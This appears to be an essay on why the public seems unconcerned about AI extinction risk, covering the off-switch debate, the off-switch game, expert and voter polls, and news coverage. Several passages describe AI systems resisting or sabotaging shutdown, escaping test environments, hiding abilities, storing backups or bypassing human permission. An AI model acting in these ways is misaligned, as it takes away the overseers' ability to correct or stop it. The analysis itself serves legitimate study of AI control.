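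In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether worry about one AI risk displaces worry about another. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a catastrophic threat. A second group read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing.

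Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In later experiments they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. If people could only worry about so much at once, reading about catastrophe should have made them less worried about present harms.

The catastrophe headlines did not consistently displace concern about present harms. In the first experiment, they raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and they also raised ratings for present harms by 0.18 points. In the third experiment, ratings for existential harm rose by 0.25 points, but the rise for present harms was smaller and could have been due to chance.

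One result in the second experiment did suggest displacement, but it did not recur in the larger third experiment. Participants in the second experiment who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had planned to test 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, enough for three or four to look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the result fell just short of statistical significance.

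Whatever they had read, participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that present harms were more likely. They rated the impact of both about equally, which is surprising for outcomes that differ so much in scale and may be another sign of scope neglect. So present harms came first because participants thought they were more likely, not because they expected them to be worse.

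The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines about extinction do not make people forget about bias or job losses, but weaker evidence about the effect of several years of news. Participants could also rate every danger highly, whereas a voter choosing two top issues has to leave the others out. The main question for explaining the public's slowness is whether worry about jobs and misinformation displaces worry about extinction. The published analysis concentrates on the effects of the catastrophe headlines, so it leaves that question open.

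### The distraction argument

Critics of extinction warnings have often assumed that concern about extinction competes with concern about present harms. In 2023, a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI was already causing harm. *Big bang, low bar*, which criticises the editorial, quotes its claim that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Britain's House of Lords took a milder position. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer problems such as cyber attacks and disinformation, but did not rule out catastrophe.

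*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* sets out the critics' argument that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is doing today. They say it does this by increasing hype and investment, letting technology executives dominate policy debates, allowing companies to steer discussion towards the future, and leading politicians to write laws about systems that do not yet exist.

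The paper finds little evidence that extinction warnings cause these effects. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Executives also dominated policy debates in other industries, usually by playing down risks. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on current problems such as faked images, and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk. One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, but anyone can check the California examples.

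The paper concedes that some trade-offs are real. Removing biased material from training data, for example, might reduce discrimination but do nothing to prevent a loss of control. The September 2026 review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* notes that Hoes and Gilardi's results count against the idea that extinction warnings distract individuals, but do not show how those warnings affect funding, expertise or regulators' attention. A person can worry about both kinds of harm at once, but an inspector who spends a week testing whether a model can help design a virus has one less week to check hiring software for bias.

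## The belief that AI can simply be switched off

People who believe AI can simply be switched off don't have to imagine superintelligence or decide how it ranks against rents and climate change. If people can stop a dangerous machine whenever they like, its intelligence hardly matters. In *Scientific American* in 2016, Russell complained that people who proposed switching AI off talked "as if superintelligent machines are too stupid to think of that possibility".

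The stronger form of this belief rests on AI's need for chips and electricity, which depend on power stations, cables and buildings that people own. A chess program that can beat every grandmaster still stops when someone unplugs it. On this view, the switch also works whatever the system's goals are, so people would not have to solve the hard problem of giving it good ones.

### Five premises

Set out as an argument, the switch intuition has five premises:

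1. Someone controls the system's power supply or hardware.
2. They notice the danger in time.
3. They are able and willing to switch the system off.
4. The system does not prevent them.
5. Switching it off ends the harm.

If all five hold, people can stop a dangerous AI. If any one fails, they may not be able to.

People who rely on the switch seldom mention all five. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* quotes Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who in 2016 responded to the idea of AI causing extinction by asking, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" He then asked whether people wouldn't turn the computers off. His questions cover noticing and acting but assume the rest. By 2023 Schmidt had come to see AI as an existential threat, mainly because of misuse. An off switch is little help against misuse if the person doing harm also controls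 the switch.

### Four systems to switch off

Whether the premises hold depends on what people are trying to turn off.

| Premise | A laptop | A bank's payment system | A computer worm | A model copied to many data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone controls the hardware | Yes, the owner | Yes, the bank and its suppliers | Thousands of separate owners | Several companies, perhaps in several countries |
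| They notice in time | Usually | Often, but money moves quickly | Often only after it has spread | Uncertain, since a harmful copy may look like a useful one |
| They are able and willing to act | Yes | Able, but reluctant | Each owner can act on one machine | Only if every operator agrees |
| The system does not prevent them | Yes | Yes | Not always | Depends on its abilities and goals |
| Stopping it ends the harm | Usually | It stops the fault but causes new harm | Only if every copy goes | Only if every copy goes |

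The laptop passes every test, and it is the case that most people know. Nearly everyone has restarted a frozen computer.

A bank's payment system can be switched off too, but doing so disrupts the lives of people who rely on it. In October 2014, the Bank of England's main payment system was down for about nine hours, which held up house purchases across Britain. An operator who suspects a fault has to weigh the disaster it might cause against the harm a shutdown would certainly cause. The more people depend on a system, the more evidence its operators will want before they stop it.

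Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, can resist being switched off without any intelligence. Conficker, which appeared in 2008, blocked its victims' access to security websites and turned off automatic updates. WannaCry, which locked people's files in May 2017 and demanded payment, had a kind of off switch. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins noticed that the worm tried to contact an unregistered web address. He registered it and found that this stopped the worm from spreading. By then English hospitals had begun cancelling thousands of appointments, and registering the address did not unlock the files that WannaCry had already locked.

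An AI model is mostly a very large file of numbers, and anyone who has the file and enough suitable chips can run it. If its developer has published the file, nobody can recall it. A large model is easier to contain than a computer worm in one respect, because it needs specialised chips that few buildings have in large numbers. But storing a copy is much easier than running one, so a shutdown might last only until someone started the model again.

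Several things could also serve as the switch. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a report on a poll of American voters, distinguishes three layers of control. Governments can restrict access to the chips that powerful systems need. A developer can withdraw access to a model or limit what it does. Operators can cut the power or the network connection to a data centre. This last layer is the closest to what most people mean by pulling the plug, and it requires the most operators to act together once copies have spread.

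### Turing and Wiener on turning off the power

In a second talk from 1951, broadcast on the BBC's Third Programme on 15 May, Turing said that even if people kept thinking machines in their place, perhaps by "turning off the power at strategic moments", humanity should feel greatly humbled. He supposed, for the sake of argument, that cutting the power would work, and thought the arrival of such machines would be unsettling anyway. Later writers often quote the sentence as a warning about control, but it doesn't claim that the switch would fail.

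The talk had little effect on the public. Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, puts the usual audience for a Third Programme broadcast at around 90,000 and reports finding only one review of any talk in the series. The reviewer disliked the idea of a thinking machine because they thought it misused the word "think", not because they feared it.

Another speaker in the series, the physicist Douglas Hartree, told listeners that a computer follows its instructions blindly and that a programmer has to think of everything in advance. Turing replied that people can give a machine orders without knowing the consequences. Hartree's view has lasted. Of the objectors to the CAIS statement, 8.8 percent expected AI to stay under human control, and most of them reasoned much as he did. But even if a machine only follows instructions, people may still fail to foresee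 when it will need to be stopped.

In 1960, Norbert Wiener argued that when a machine works faster than people can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He compared this to ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles work but send back no information about where the limbs are, so the patient can move but cannot stand up. People with a working off switch would be in a similar position if they didn't get information about the machine in time to use it.

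Wiener did not think this required a machine cleverer than people. In one of his examples, a program maximises a bottle factory's output. The owner takes six months to learn that production should have stopped, and goes bankrupt as a result. Another example was a draughts program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play, and nobody could predict which moves it would learn.

In 2012, a faulty program at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, began sending unintended orders, and the firm lost about $440 million in roughly 45 minutes. The staff controlled every computer involved and wanted to stop the trading, but they did not know which part of the system was at fault, and one attempted repair made the losses worse.

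### The coffee robot

The argument that a capable system would resist being switched off came after Wiener, who described machines that did not resist. Russell gave the argument its best-known form: a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. The line sums up the fourth step of the case for extinction risk, that a system would avoid shutdown only because it could not otherwise reach its goal.

Russell (2019), in an essay for *The New York Times*, distinguished the danger of superintelligence from the Hollywood plot in which a humanoid robot becomes conscious and decides to hate people. Machines have only the objectives people give them, and a more intelligent machine is more likely to achieve its objective.

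The computer scientist Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, disagreed. *Don't Fear the Terminator* (LeCun, 2019) argues that AI never had to evolve, so it never developed the survival instinct that leads animals to dominate others. Russell replied with a simple decision problem in an online exchange, recorded in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. A robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee, a person might switch it off, and the robot can press a button that disables the person first. Russell held that the best strategy for fetching coffee must include pressing the button, even if the robot has no survival instinct or hatred.

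Suppose fetching the coffee is worth 1 to a robot, and there is a 1 percent chance that the person will switch it off on the way. Leaving the person alone is then worth 0.99 on average, while pressing a button that prevents the switch-off is worth 1. The difference is tiny, but it is enough to make pressing the button the better choice if doing so has no penalty. If the robot's designers subtract more than 0.01 for pressing the button, the robot does better by not pressing it.

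So Russell's conclusion holds for a robot that cares only about coffee, and critics can fairly say that nobody would build one. But a penalty for disabling the off button is harder to write than it looks. The robot could also lock the kitchen door, or fetch the coffee before the person wakes up. Designers would have to penalize every action that stops the person from pressing the button in time, including some they had not thought of.

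In another reply, reproduced on the French website Parlons Futur, LeCun said that once the robot has brought the coffee, its reason for self-preservation disappears and "You can turn it off." That is right for a task with a clear end, but many tasks people would want to give a very capable system, such as running a power grid or increasing a company's profits, have no clear end.

### The off-switch game

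If designers can't list every way a system could avoid shutdown, they might instead build one that has a reason to allow it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) uses a simple mathematical model to show how this could work.

The game has two players, a human and a robot that aims to benefit the human. The robot is considering an action but isn't sure whether the human would want it. The robot moves first. It can act at once, bypassing the switch, or switch itself off. It can also defer, which means announcing its plan and waiting for the human to let it proceed or switch it off.

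Suppose a gardening robot is deciding whether to cut down a tree, an action worth *U* to its owner. The robot estimates a 60 percent chance that the owner would be glad to lose the tree (*U* = +10) and a 40 percent chance that the owner loves it (*U* = −10). Switching off is worth 0.

- If the robot acts at once, the average result is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- If it defers to an owner who always chooses correctly, the owner allows the good action and blocks the bad one. The average result is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

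Deferring is better by 4. In general, the gain from deferring to a rational human is

E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0)

where E means the average over everything the robot thinks possible. The first term is what the robot expects if the human chooses after learning *U*. The second is the best it can do by itself, either acting or switching off. The gain is never negative, and it is above zero whenever the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad. Being switched off then tells the robot that its plan was a mistake, so it has no reason to disable the switch.

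A robot that is unsure whether its action is right has a reason to let a person switch it off, because the person's choice gives it information about whether to proceed. If the switch went off at random, the robot would learn nothing and would never do better by waiting.

Human error reduces the value of deferring. Suppose the owner has the same probability *e* of choosing wrongly whether the tree should stay or go. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e*, which simplifies to 6 − 10*e*. At an error rate of 10 percent, deferring is worth 5, compared with 2 for acting at once. At 40 percent, both are worth 2. Above that rate, the robot serves its owner better by ignoring the switch.

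The robot's confidence also matters. In the table, the stakes stay the same and the only thing that changes is how sure the robot is that the owner wants the tree gone.

| Robot's confidence | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect human | Gain | Error rate at which the gain vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 | 40% |
| 75% | 5 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 25% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 1 | 10% |
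| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 1% |

When either mistake would be equally bad, the robot should defer to the human only as long as the human is wrong less often than the robot would be. A robot that is right 99 times in 100 would therefore have reason to override a person who is right 95 times in 100. The designers of a superintelligence could not count on human judgement being better than the system's.

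Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same pattern with a more realistic model of error, in which people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board. It would be irresponsible for the car to let the toddler switch it off, so allowing shutdown isn't always the safe choice.

Designers can't make the robot as uncertain as possible, either. A robot with no idea what its owner wants would ask about everything and make poor proposals. In the model, greater uncertainty makes the robot easier to correct but less useful, and this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from.

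### What the game assumes

The largest assumption, and the one that people who fear loss of control doubt, is that the robot is trying to benefit the human at all. The coffee robot has no reason to consult its owner, because nothing the owner does could change how much it values the coffee.

The game also assumes that the robot loses nothing by asking, that the players interact only once, and that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what the human wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, find out what it needed to know, and only then decide whether to act. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) dropped the original's specific probability distributions, calling them typically unrealistic, and worked out the robot's best choice for any pattern of belief and human error.

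In the original game the human also knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues removed that assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) and found that a robot can have good reason to bypass even a perfectly rational human. In their example, an AI assistant has obtained code to delete files from a person's computer. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely.

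| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the person can't tell which code it has. A person with version 1.0 should refuse, since running the code would average −1, and a person with version 2.0 should agree, since it would average +2. This policy averages 1 over all four cases. The assistant does better if it runs version 1.0 code without asking, since at worst that code fails harmlessly, and asks only about version 2.0 code. That policy averages 1.75.

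The assistant shares the person's goals, and the person is better off on average when it sometimes acts without permission. But an observer could not easily tell this assistant from an AI system with bad intentions. Garber and colleagues also found that obvious remedies, such as giving the person more information or letting the two exchange short messages, sometimes make the assistant defer less.

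Researchers are still working on the problem. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) criticises an earlier version of the game because its robot never learns the human's preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) sets out what a solution has to achieve. A system must shut down safely when someone activates the shutdown mechanism, neither block nor trigger that mechanism itself, and otherwise do its job well. The last two requirements rule out a system that is safe only because it always switches itself off.

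These results concern ideal players, so they don't predict what actual AI systems will do. In controlled tests, some frontier models have resisted or sabotaged attempts to shut them down. Developers therefore have to ensure that a system won't interfere with being switched off, and can't assume it won't just because machines lack a survival instinct.

### Many chances to intervene

Critics can give up the single switch and still expect people to stay in control. A superintelligence would have to pass many points on its way to destroying humanity, and people could stop it at any of them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* calls this the checkpoints argument and identifies five such points:

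- People decide whether to build a superintelligence.
- They decide whether to give up control of the energy, chips and other resources it needs.
- They decide whether to automate the whole economy.
- They decide whether to give it access to weapons of mass destruction.
- If it becomes threatening, they can shut it down.

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued that people could avoid the danger at the outset. His advice about an all-powerful, tamperproof doomsday computer was "don't build one." Blake Richards and colleagues relied more on later chances to intervene. They argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would want to keep humanity alive for as long as it depended on human workers, and that people would have many opportunities to reconsider before they automated the whole economy.

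The argument that several safeguards would stop a dangerous system is better than the argument that someone could unplug it, because it doesn't need any one safeguard to be reliable. Suppose each of five checkpoints has only a 60 percent chance of stopping the system. If they work independently, the chance that all five fail is 0.4 to the fifth power, or about 1 percent. People who find extinction likely often multiply the probabilities of the steps a machine must take, and a critic can do the same with the safeguard failures it would need.

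The argument is weak because it assumes that the checkpoints fail independently. If there is a 20 percent chance that the system conceals what it can do, and this deception would make people fail at every checkpoint, then the chance of complete failure is at least 20 percent, however many checkpoints there are. Competition could also cause failures at more than one checkpoint. A government that builds a risky system because a rival is building one may connect it to weapons for the same reason.

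The paper treats the checkpoints before and after the creation of a superintelligence differently, and argues that relying on the later ones underestimates the machine. Besides earning money and manipulating people, a superintelligence could break into military networks without permission. It could become so entangled with power grids and banks that turning it off would cause widespread disruption. It could also store backups in many places or threaten retaliation. The Spectator's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book notes that a machine that had to trick or bribe people could still be unplugged, but not once it had copied itself everywhere.

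This part of the reply comes close to assuming its conclusion, because no switch could stop a superintelligence that can do whatever its goals require. A critic can answer that a system would have to make its copies and break into its first network while people could still shut it down. The real disagreement is over how long that period would last and whether anyone would recognise it. Operators would have many chances to catch a failed attempt if the system improved over years, but they might have none if it improved over days or hid its abilities.

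The paper considers deciding not to build a superintelligence more promising than trying to switch one off. The obstacles to that decision do not depend on what a superintelligence could do. People would have to recognise a dangerous system before it existed, although models sometimes develop abilities that their developers did not predict. They would then have to agree to stop, and no laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute's open letter requested. Even with a checkpoint at which they could intervene, people would need a reason to do so that outweighed what they would lose.

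### Which experts believe it

Some AI experts also believe that AI can simply be switched off. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with research or professional experience in AI, most of them academics. Thirty-five percent agreed that "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

Field found less agreement among respondents who were familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems that become more capable than humans. Of those who said they knew at least a fair amount about it, 15 percent agreed with the statement about turning AI off, compared with 41 percent of the others.

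The gap suggests that experts trust the off switch partly because they haven't come across the arguments against it. But only about 26 people, 23 percent of the sample, knew the subject well, so the 15 percent represents about four people. Chance alone would seldom produce so large a difference, but the make-up of the groups might explain it. About ten of the 111 people in the sample were AI safety researchers, who rejected the statement almost unanimously, with an average of 1.3 on a scale from 1 to 5. Academics averaged 2.9 and people in industry 2.7. If all ten safety researchers were in the familiar group and none agreed with the statement, about four of the other 16 people in that group agreed, or 25 percent.

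Cause and effect could also run the other way, since people who already doubt that AI can be controlled have more reason to study how to control it. In the survey, Field had participants read a short passage, which in some cases argued that AI was dangerous, and their opinions hardly changed. This counts against the idea that more information would change minds. Only about one in ten of the people Field invited took part, so the sample may not represent the profession.

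The experts who trusted the off switch also tended to think that future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own, and that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. Someone with that view could lose confidence in the switch and still feel safe, because a tool has no reason to resist being turned off.

### What voters mean when they ask for a switch

The AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely American voters in June 2026 whether the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. Eighty-six percent agreed and 6 percent disagreed. Support was almost as high among Republicans (83 percent) as among Democrats (88 percent), and lowest among voters aged 18 to 34, at 74 percent.

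The question was about whether AI should have an off switch, so the answers may not reflect widespread faith that such switches exist or work. People can demand working brakes on every car because they trust brakes, or because they have heard of a car without them.

Other answers in the same poll suggest doubt about whether AI can be controlled. Eighty-four percent agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should make sure someone addresses it. At least 70 percent must have agreed with both this statement and the earlier one, since the two shares add up to 170 percent. Eighty-two percent said companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control, which suggests that most of them did not take control for granted.

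The figures are probably somewhat inflated. For all three questions, people had to agree or disagree with a statement, a format that tends to increase agreement, and they gave up nothing by supporting a safety device. The statement about Congress also combined two claims, so some people who agreed with it may have believed only one of them.

Still, most of these voters seem to have believed that people could lose control of AI and that a switch would help, so they partly kept the intuition that AI can be switched off. They doubted that a reliable switch existed, but apparently not that someone could build one, and the question included no description of how it would work. Someone who expects engineers to build the switch when it is needed may feel nearly as calm as someone who thinks it already exists.

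Confidence in human control looks weaker still when pollsters ask what will happen rather than what should. Even in October 2025, before the 2026 incidents in which AI agents got out of their test environments, 63 percent of Americans told YouGov that they expected AI to advance beyond human control. People who expect that can hardly also believe that AI can always be turned off, unless they take "control" to mean something less than the ability to shut it down.

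If survey respondents answered consistently, no more than 37 percent of Americans could have been trusting that AI could be switched off by late 2025, and some of those were unsure. The belief may have kept that minority from worrying. It does not explain why the larger group, who expected AI to escape human control, seldom counted it among the problems that mattered most to them.

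## News coverage, films and trust in the people who warn

Few people have worked through the argument about superintelligence. Most people who have heard of the danger know of it from news reports, films and remarks by people in the AI industry. The public may have stayed calm because the news seldom mentioned extinction, because films had made it look like fiction, or because people distrusted whoever was warning them. Some media critics, however, complain that journalists gave extinction far too much attention.

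### How much AI news was about extinction

Extinction and loss of control took up a small part of AI news in the largest count. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI, published between January 2022 and October 2024 by 168 news outlets in 27 countries. They used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to pick out the articles that reported harm and sort each harm into a category. "Existential risks" covered threats to the human race, loss of control, and AI systems working against human interests.

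Of the 16,312 articles that reported harm, about 1,180 (7.24 percent) mentioned an existential risk. That is fewer than 3 in every 100 articles about AI. About half of the articles that reported harm mentioned societal risks such as job loss and political deception, and a third mentioned legal risks such as bias and invasions of privacy.

These figures are rough. Allaham and colleagues compared GPT-4o's sorting of 1,060 harms with their own and found that it had put 14.6 percent in a plainly wrong category. They also retrieved only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, partly because of paywalls. *How Not to* (Kayser-Bril, 2024) describes how the research group AlgorithmWatch tried and failed to analyse newspapers with ChatGPT, though the model was probably not to blame.

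Spanish coverage seems at first to contradict the global count. For *Artificial intelligence in the public debate*, García-Orosa, González-Arias and colleagues (2026) collected 2,705 articles that six Spanish news outlets published in the year after ChatGPT's launch. They searched for the word "risk" and found 547 statements that specified who or what AI might harm. The largest group, about 28 percent, concerned harm to civilisation and humanity.

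That category is wider than extinction, since it includes autonomous weapons, disinformation and espionage. The search term also picks up phrases such as "existential risk" but misses reports of lost jobs that don't contain the term. Much of the remaining difference comes from the denominators the researchers used.

| Sample | Share of reported harms or risks | For every 100 articles about AI |
|---|---|---|
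| 27 countries (Allaham and colleagues) | 7% of articles reporting harm | About 3 articles |
| Spain (García-Orosa and colleagues) | 28% of statements about risk | About 6 statements |

In Spain, about one in every 18 news articles on AI mentioned the end of humanity, though the subject came up fairly often in articles about AI's dangers.

### Coverage over time

Before ChatGPT, most AI news was about business and technology. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024) cites a study of five large American newspapers in which those subjects dominated AI coverage between 2009 and 2018. Another study, of 30 years of *The New York Times*, found a mostly optimistic tone, although concern about losing control of AI grew in the later years.

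After ChatGPT launched in November 2022, the share of AI news articles containing language about danger rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent, and the language of warning became about three times as common, according to *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024). These words can refer to harms such as fraud as well as to extinction.

Coverage of extinction rose and fell with events. The Spanish sample had about 10 statements about civilisation and humanity for every 100 AI articles in April, May and November 2023, and about 3 in the other nine months. García-Orosa and colleagues link the May peak to the CAIS statement and the November peak to the AI Safety Summit, a meeting of governments and experts in Britain. But the CAIS statement came out on 30 May, too late to explain most of that month's total. Hinton's departure from Google earlier in the month probably also contributed.

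By early 2026, some observers thought the subject had faded. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), published in March, recalled the warnings of 2023 and concluded that people had moved on to using AI for work and school. But coverage of AI's risks in general had kept growing. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) reports that such articles rose from 0.31 percent of *The Wall Street Journal* in 2016 to 7.70 percent in 2025.

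The polls only partly follow this pattern. Prompted concern fell between April 2023 and the end of 2024, which may be because people were forgetting an old story. But unprompted awareness doubled between April 2023 and December 2025. If talk of extinction did fade, something else must have kept the idea in people's minds, perhaps the amount of news about AI. The counts by Allaham and García-Orosa end before 2025, so they cannot show whether this happened or how much coverage the warnings of September 2026 received.

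Communication researchers have argued since the 1970s that news coverage influences which issues people consider important. If so, scarce coverage would better explain why people ranked AI low, or left it off a list of possible causes of extinction, than why they might think it safe. Readers' interests can also influence coverage, because editors choose stories they expect readers to care about.

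### Gloomy news among gloomier news

AI stories may also not have stood out. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, used language models to judge the tone of 12,924 articles from 12 news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. About 33 percent of North American articles about AI were negative, compared with 13 to 15 percent in the other regions.

North American outlets were even more negative about other subjects. About 41 percent of their articles that mentioned AI only in passing or matched the search by accident were negative. An American reader would therefore have found AI stories more negative than an Indian reader did, but no more negative than the rest of the newspaper. The comparison articles came from the same keyword search, so they may not represent the news as a whole.

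Journalists may also have made AI seem beyond anyone's influence. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* that found a recurring assumption of "open-ended technological inevitability". A reader who shares that assumption could believe the warnings and still see no point in thinking about them. The study did not test how readers reacted.

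The politics of news outlets did not predict who would later become worried. In the 27-country sample, right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1 percent of their articles about AI's harms, and left-leaning ones in 6.8 percent. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same three researchers, reports a similar contrast in the United States, where right-leaning outlets covering AI safety concentrated on extinction and loss of control, while left-leaning ones wrote about systems that were unreliable or easy to misuse. Yet it was among liberals that concern about the end of humanity rose between 2023 and September 2026.

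### Searches for "AI extinction"

Trippenbach and colleagues report that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the Future of Life Institute's open letter, the CAIS statement and the British summit. They take this as a sign that the warnings did not engage the public.

Low search interest is weak evidence of indifference. Google Trends, the usual source of such data, scores a term from 0 to 100 relative to the highest point in the chosen comparison and doesn't show the number of searches. A term can therefore score near zero even if many people searched for it, because another term was far more popular. People worried about extinction may also search for something else, such as "will AI kill us", or not search at all because they feel they have learned enough from the news.

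Search data can also jump for no clear reason. *Why did interest in AI risk and AI safety spike in June*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, is about a sharp rise in searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" that began on 5 June 2025 and ended overnight on 1 August. One participant suggested a European Union consultation on AI rules that opened on 6 June as the cause, but could not explain the sudden end. Public interest rarely stops overnight, so automated searches or a change in Google's data seem at least as likely as the cause.

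Even so, years of warnings about extinction brought no rise in searches about AI regulation like the one after the chatbot suicide of 2025.

### Two views of *The Terminator*

Some people think films such as *The Terminator* help audiences imagine a danger with no precedent. Benj Edwards, a reporter at the technology site Ars Technica, said in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* that people who grew up with such stories have been "primed and conditioned" to expect a takeover. Others think the films make the danger look like make-believe. A 2023 essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, opens its case against prioritising extinction risk by calling extinction "a well-known Hollywood plotline".

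Trippenbach and colleagues think films give people reference points for loss of control over AI, but also make an AI takeover seem as fictional as a superhero villain.

A viewer could learn from films that machines may resist being switched off, and still expect people to win. In *Terminator 2* (1991), a military computer network starts a nuclear war after its operators try to shut it down. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), a spaceship's computer kills members of its crew after learning that they may disconnect it. In both stories, the machine resists shutdown to protect itself or its mission. But most people remember *The Terminator* for a metal skeleton with red eyes, which people can see and fight, and the surviving astronaut in *2001* does disconnect the computer.

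Researchers could test the two claims against each other by showing a film to some people and not to others, then asking both groups how easily they can picture an AI catastrophe and how likely they think it is. If films work mainly as examples, viewers should find a catastrophe both easier to picture and more likely than non-viewers do. If films make the danger look like fiction, viewers should find it easier to picture but no more likely, or even less likely. No study of this kind seems to have settled the question.

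Surveys are little help in judging the influence of films, because people cited films to support what they already thought, both when dismissing the CAIS statement and when telling Pew why they rated AI's risks as high. Films from 1968 and 1991 also cannot explain why awareness rose between 2022 and 2026, though they may have affected how people pictured the danger once they had heard of it.

### Distrust of AI companies

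Most Americans do not trust the people who run AI companies. In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 74 percent had little or no trust in them, including 45 percent who had none at all. Only 3 percent had a lot. Trippenbach and colleagues report that in the Seismic Foundation's five-country survey of June 2025, 42 percent thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33 percent thought they did.

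Distrust could make people calmer or more worried. If a chief executive says that AI might kill everyone, people who think executives are dishonest may ignore the warning, while those who think executives are reckless may be more afraid because executives are in charge of the technology.

Distrust did not generally keep people calm in 2026. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. That share and the share who distrusted the leaders add up to 147 percent, so at least 47 percent of adults both distrusted the leaders and worried about survival. The totals do not show whether distrustful people worried more or less than the rest, and a 2026 poll cannot show how distrust affected anyone in 2023.

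### Are the warnings advertising?

The suspicion that AI companies exaggerate the danger for their own benefit became prominent in September 2026. Researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, supported him in a post and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people saw the post, which came weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, as a blunder or "fear marketing".

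Several writers have argued that the technology industry itself promotes the idea that AI could end humanity. Bode (2026) argued in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* that the industry had persuaded the press to spread "hyperbolic doomsday gibberish". In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball called extinction a story "imposed by the AI industry itself". Some also argue that the idea is a distraction. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) cites Meredith Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff, two critics of the industry, for the view that talk of a takeover draws attention away from the economic power technology companies already hold.

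The reasoning behind the charge of advertising runs roughly as follows:

1. AI companies gain when investors, customers and governments believe that their products are powerful.
2. A warning that a product could end humanity implies that it is powerful.
3. So the companies have a reason to give such warnings even if the danger is not real.
4. So their warnings are not evidence that it is real.

Suppose the fifty-year-old nurse thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the danger is real. If the nurse believes that a company would be equally likely to warn people whether or not the danger was real, the company's warning should leave that estimate at 10 percent. The nurse can reasonably ignore the warning, but that doesn't justify concluding that AI is safe. Critics who go from "they would say that anyway" to "so it isn't true" need a further argument.

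The third step is also open to dispute, because companies rarely use fear to sell a product. García-Orosa and colleagues cite research noting that corporations played down or denied the risks of nuclear energy and genetically modified food. Warnings can also lead to rules that companies don't want. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86 percent of adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

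Critics reply that warnings about machines in the distant future may do a company little harm, and may even delay rules that would affect its present business. In 2023, a Spanish journalist wrote that companies such as OpenAI would rather have politicians debate a future apocalypse than pass laws restricting their expansion. If that is the motive, the companies are trying to influence legislators more than customers.

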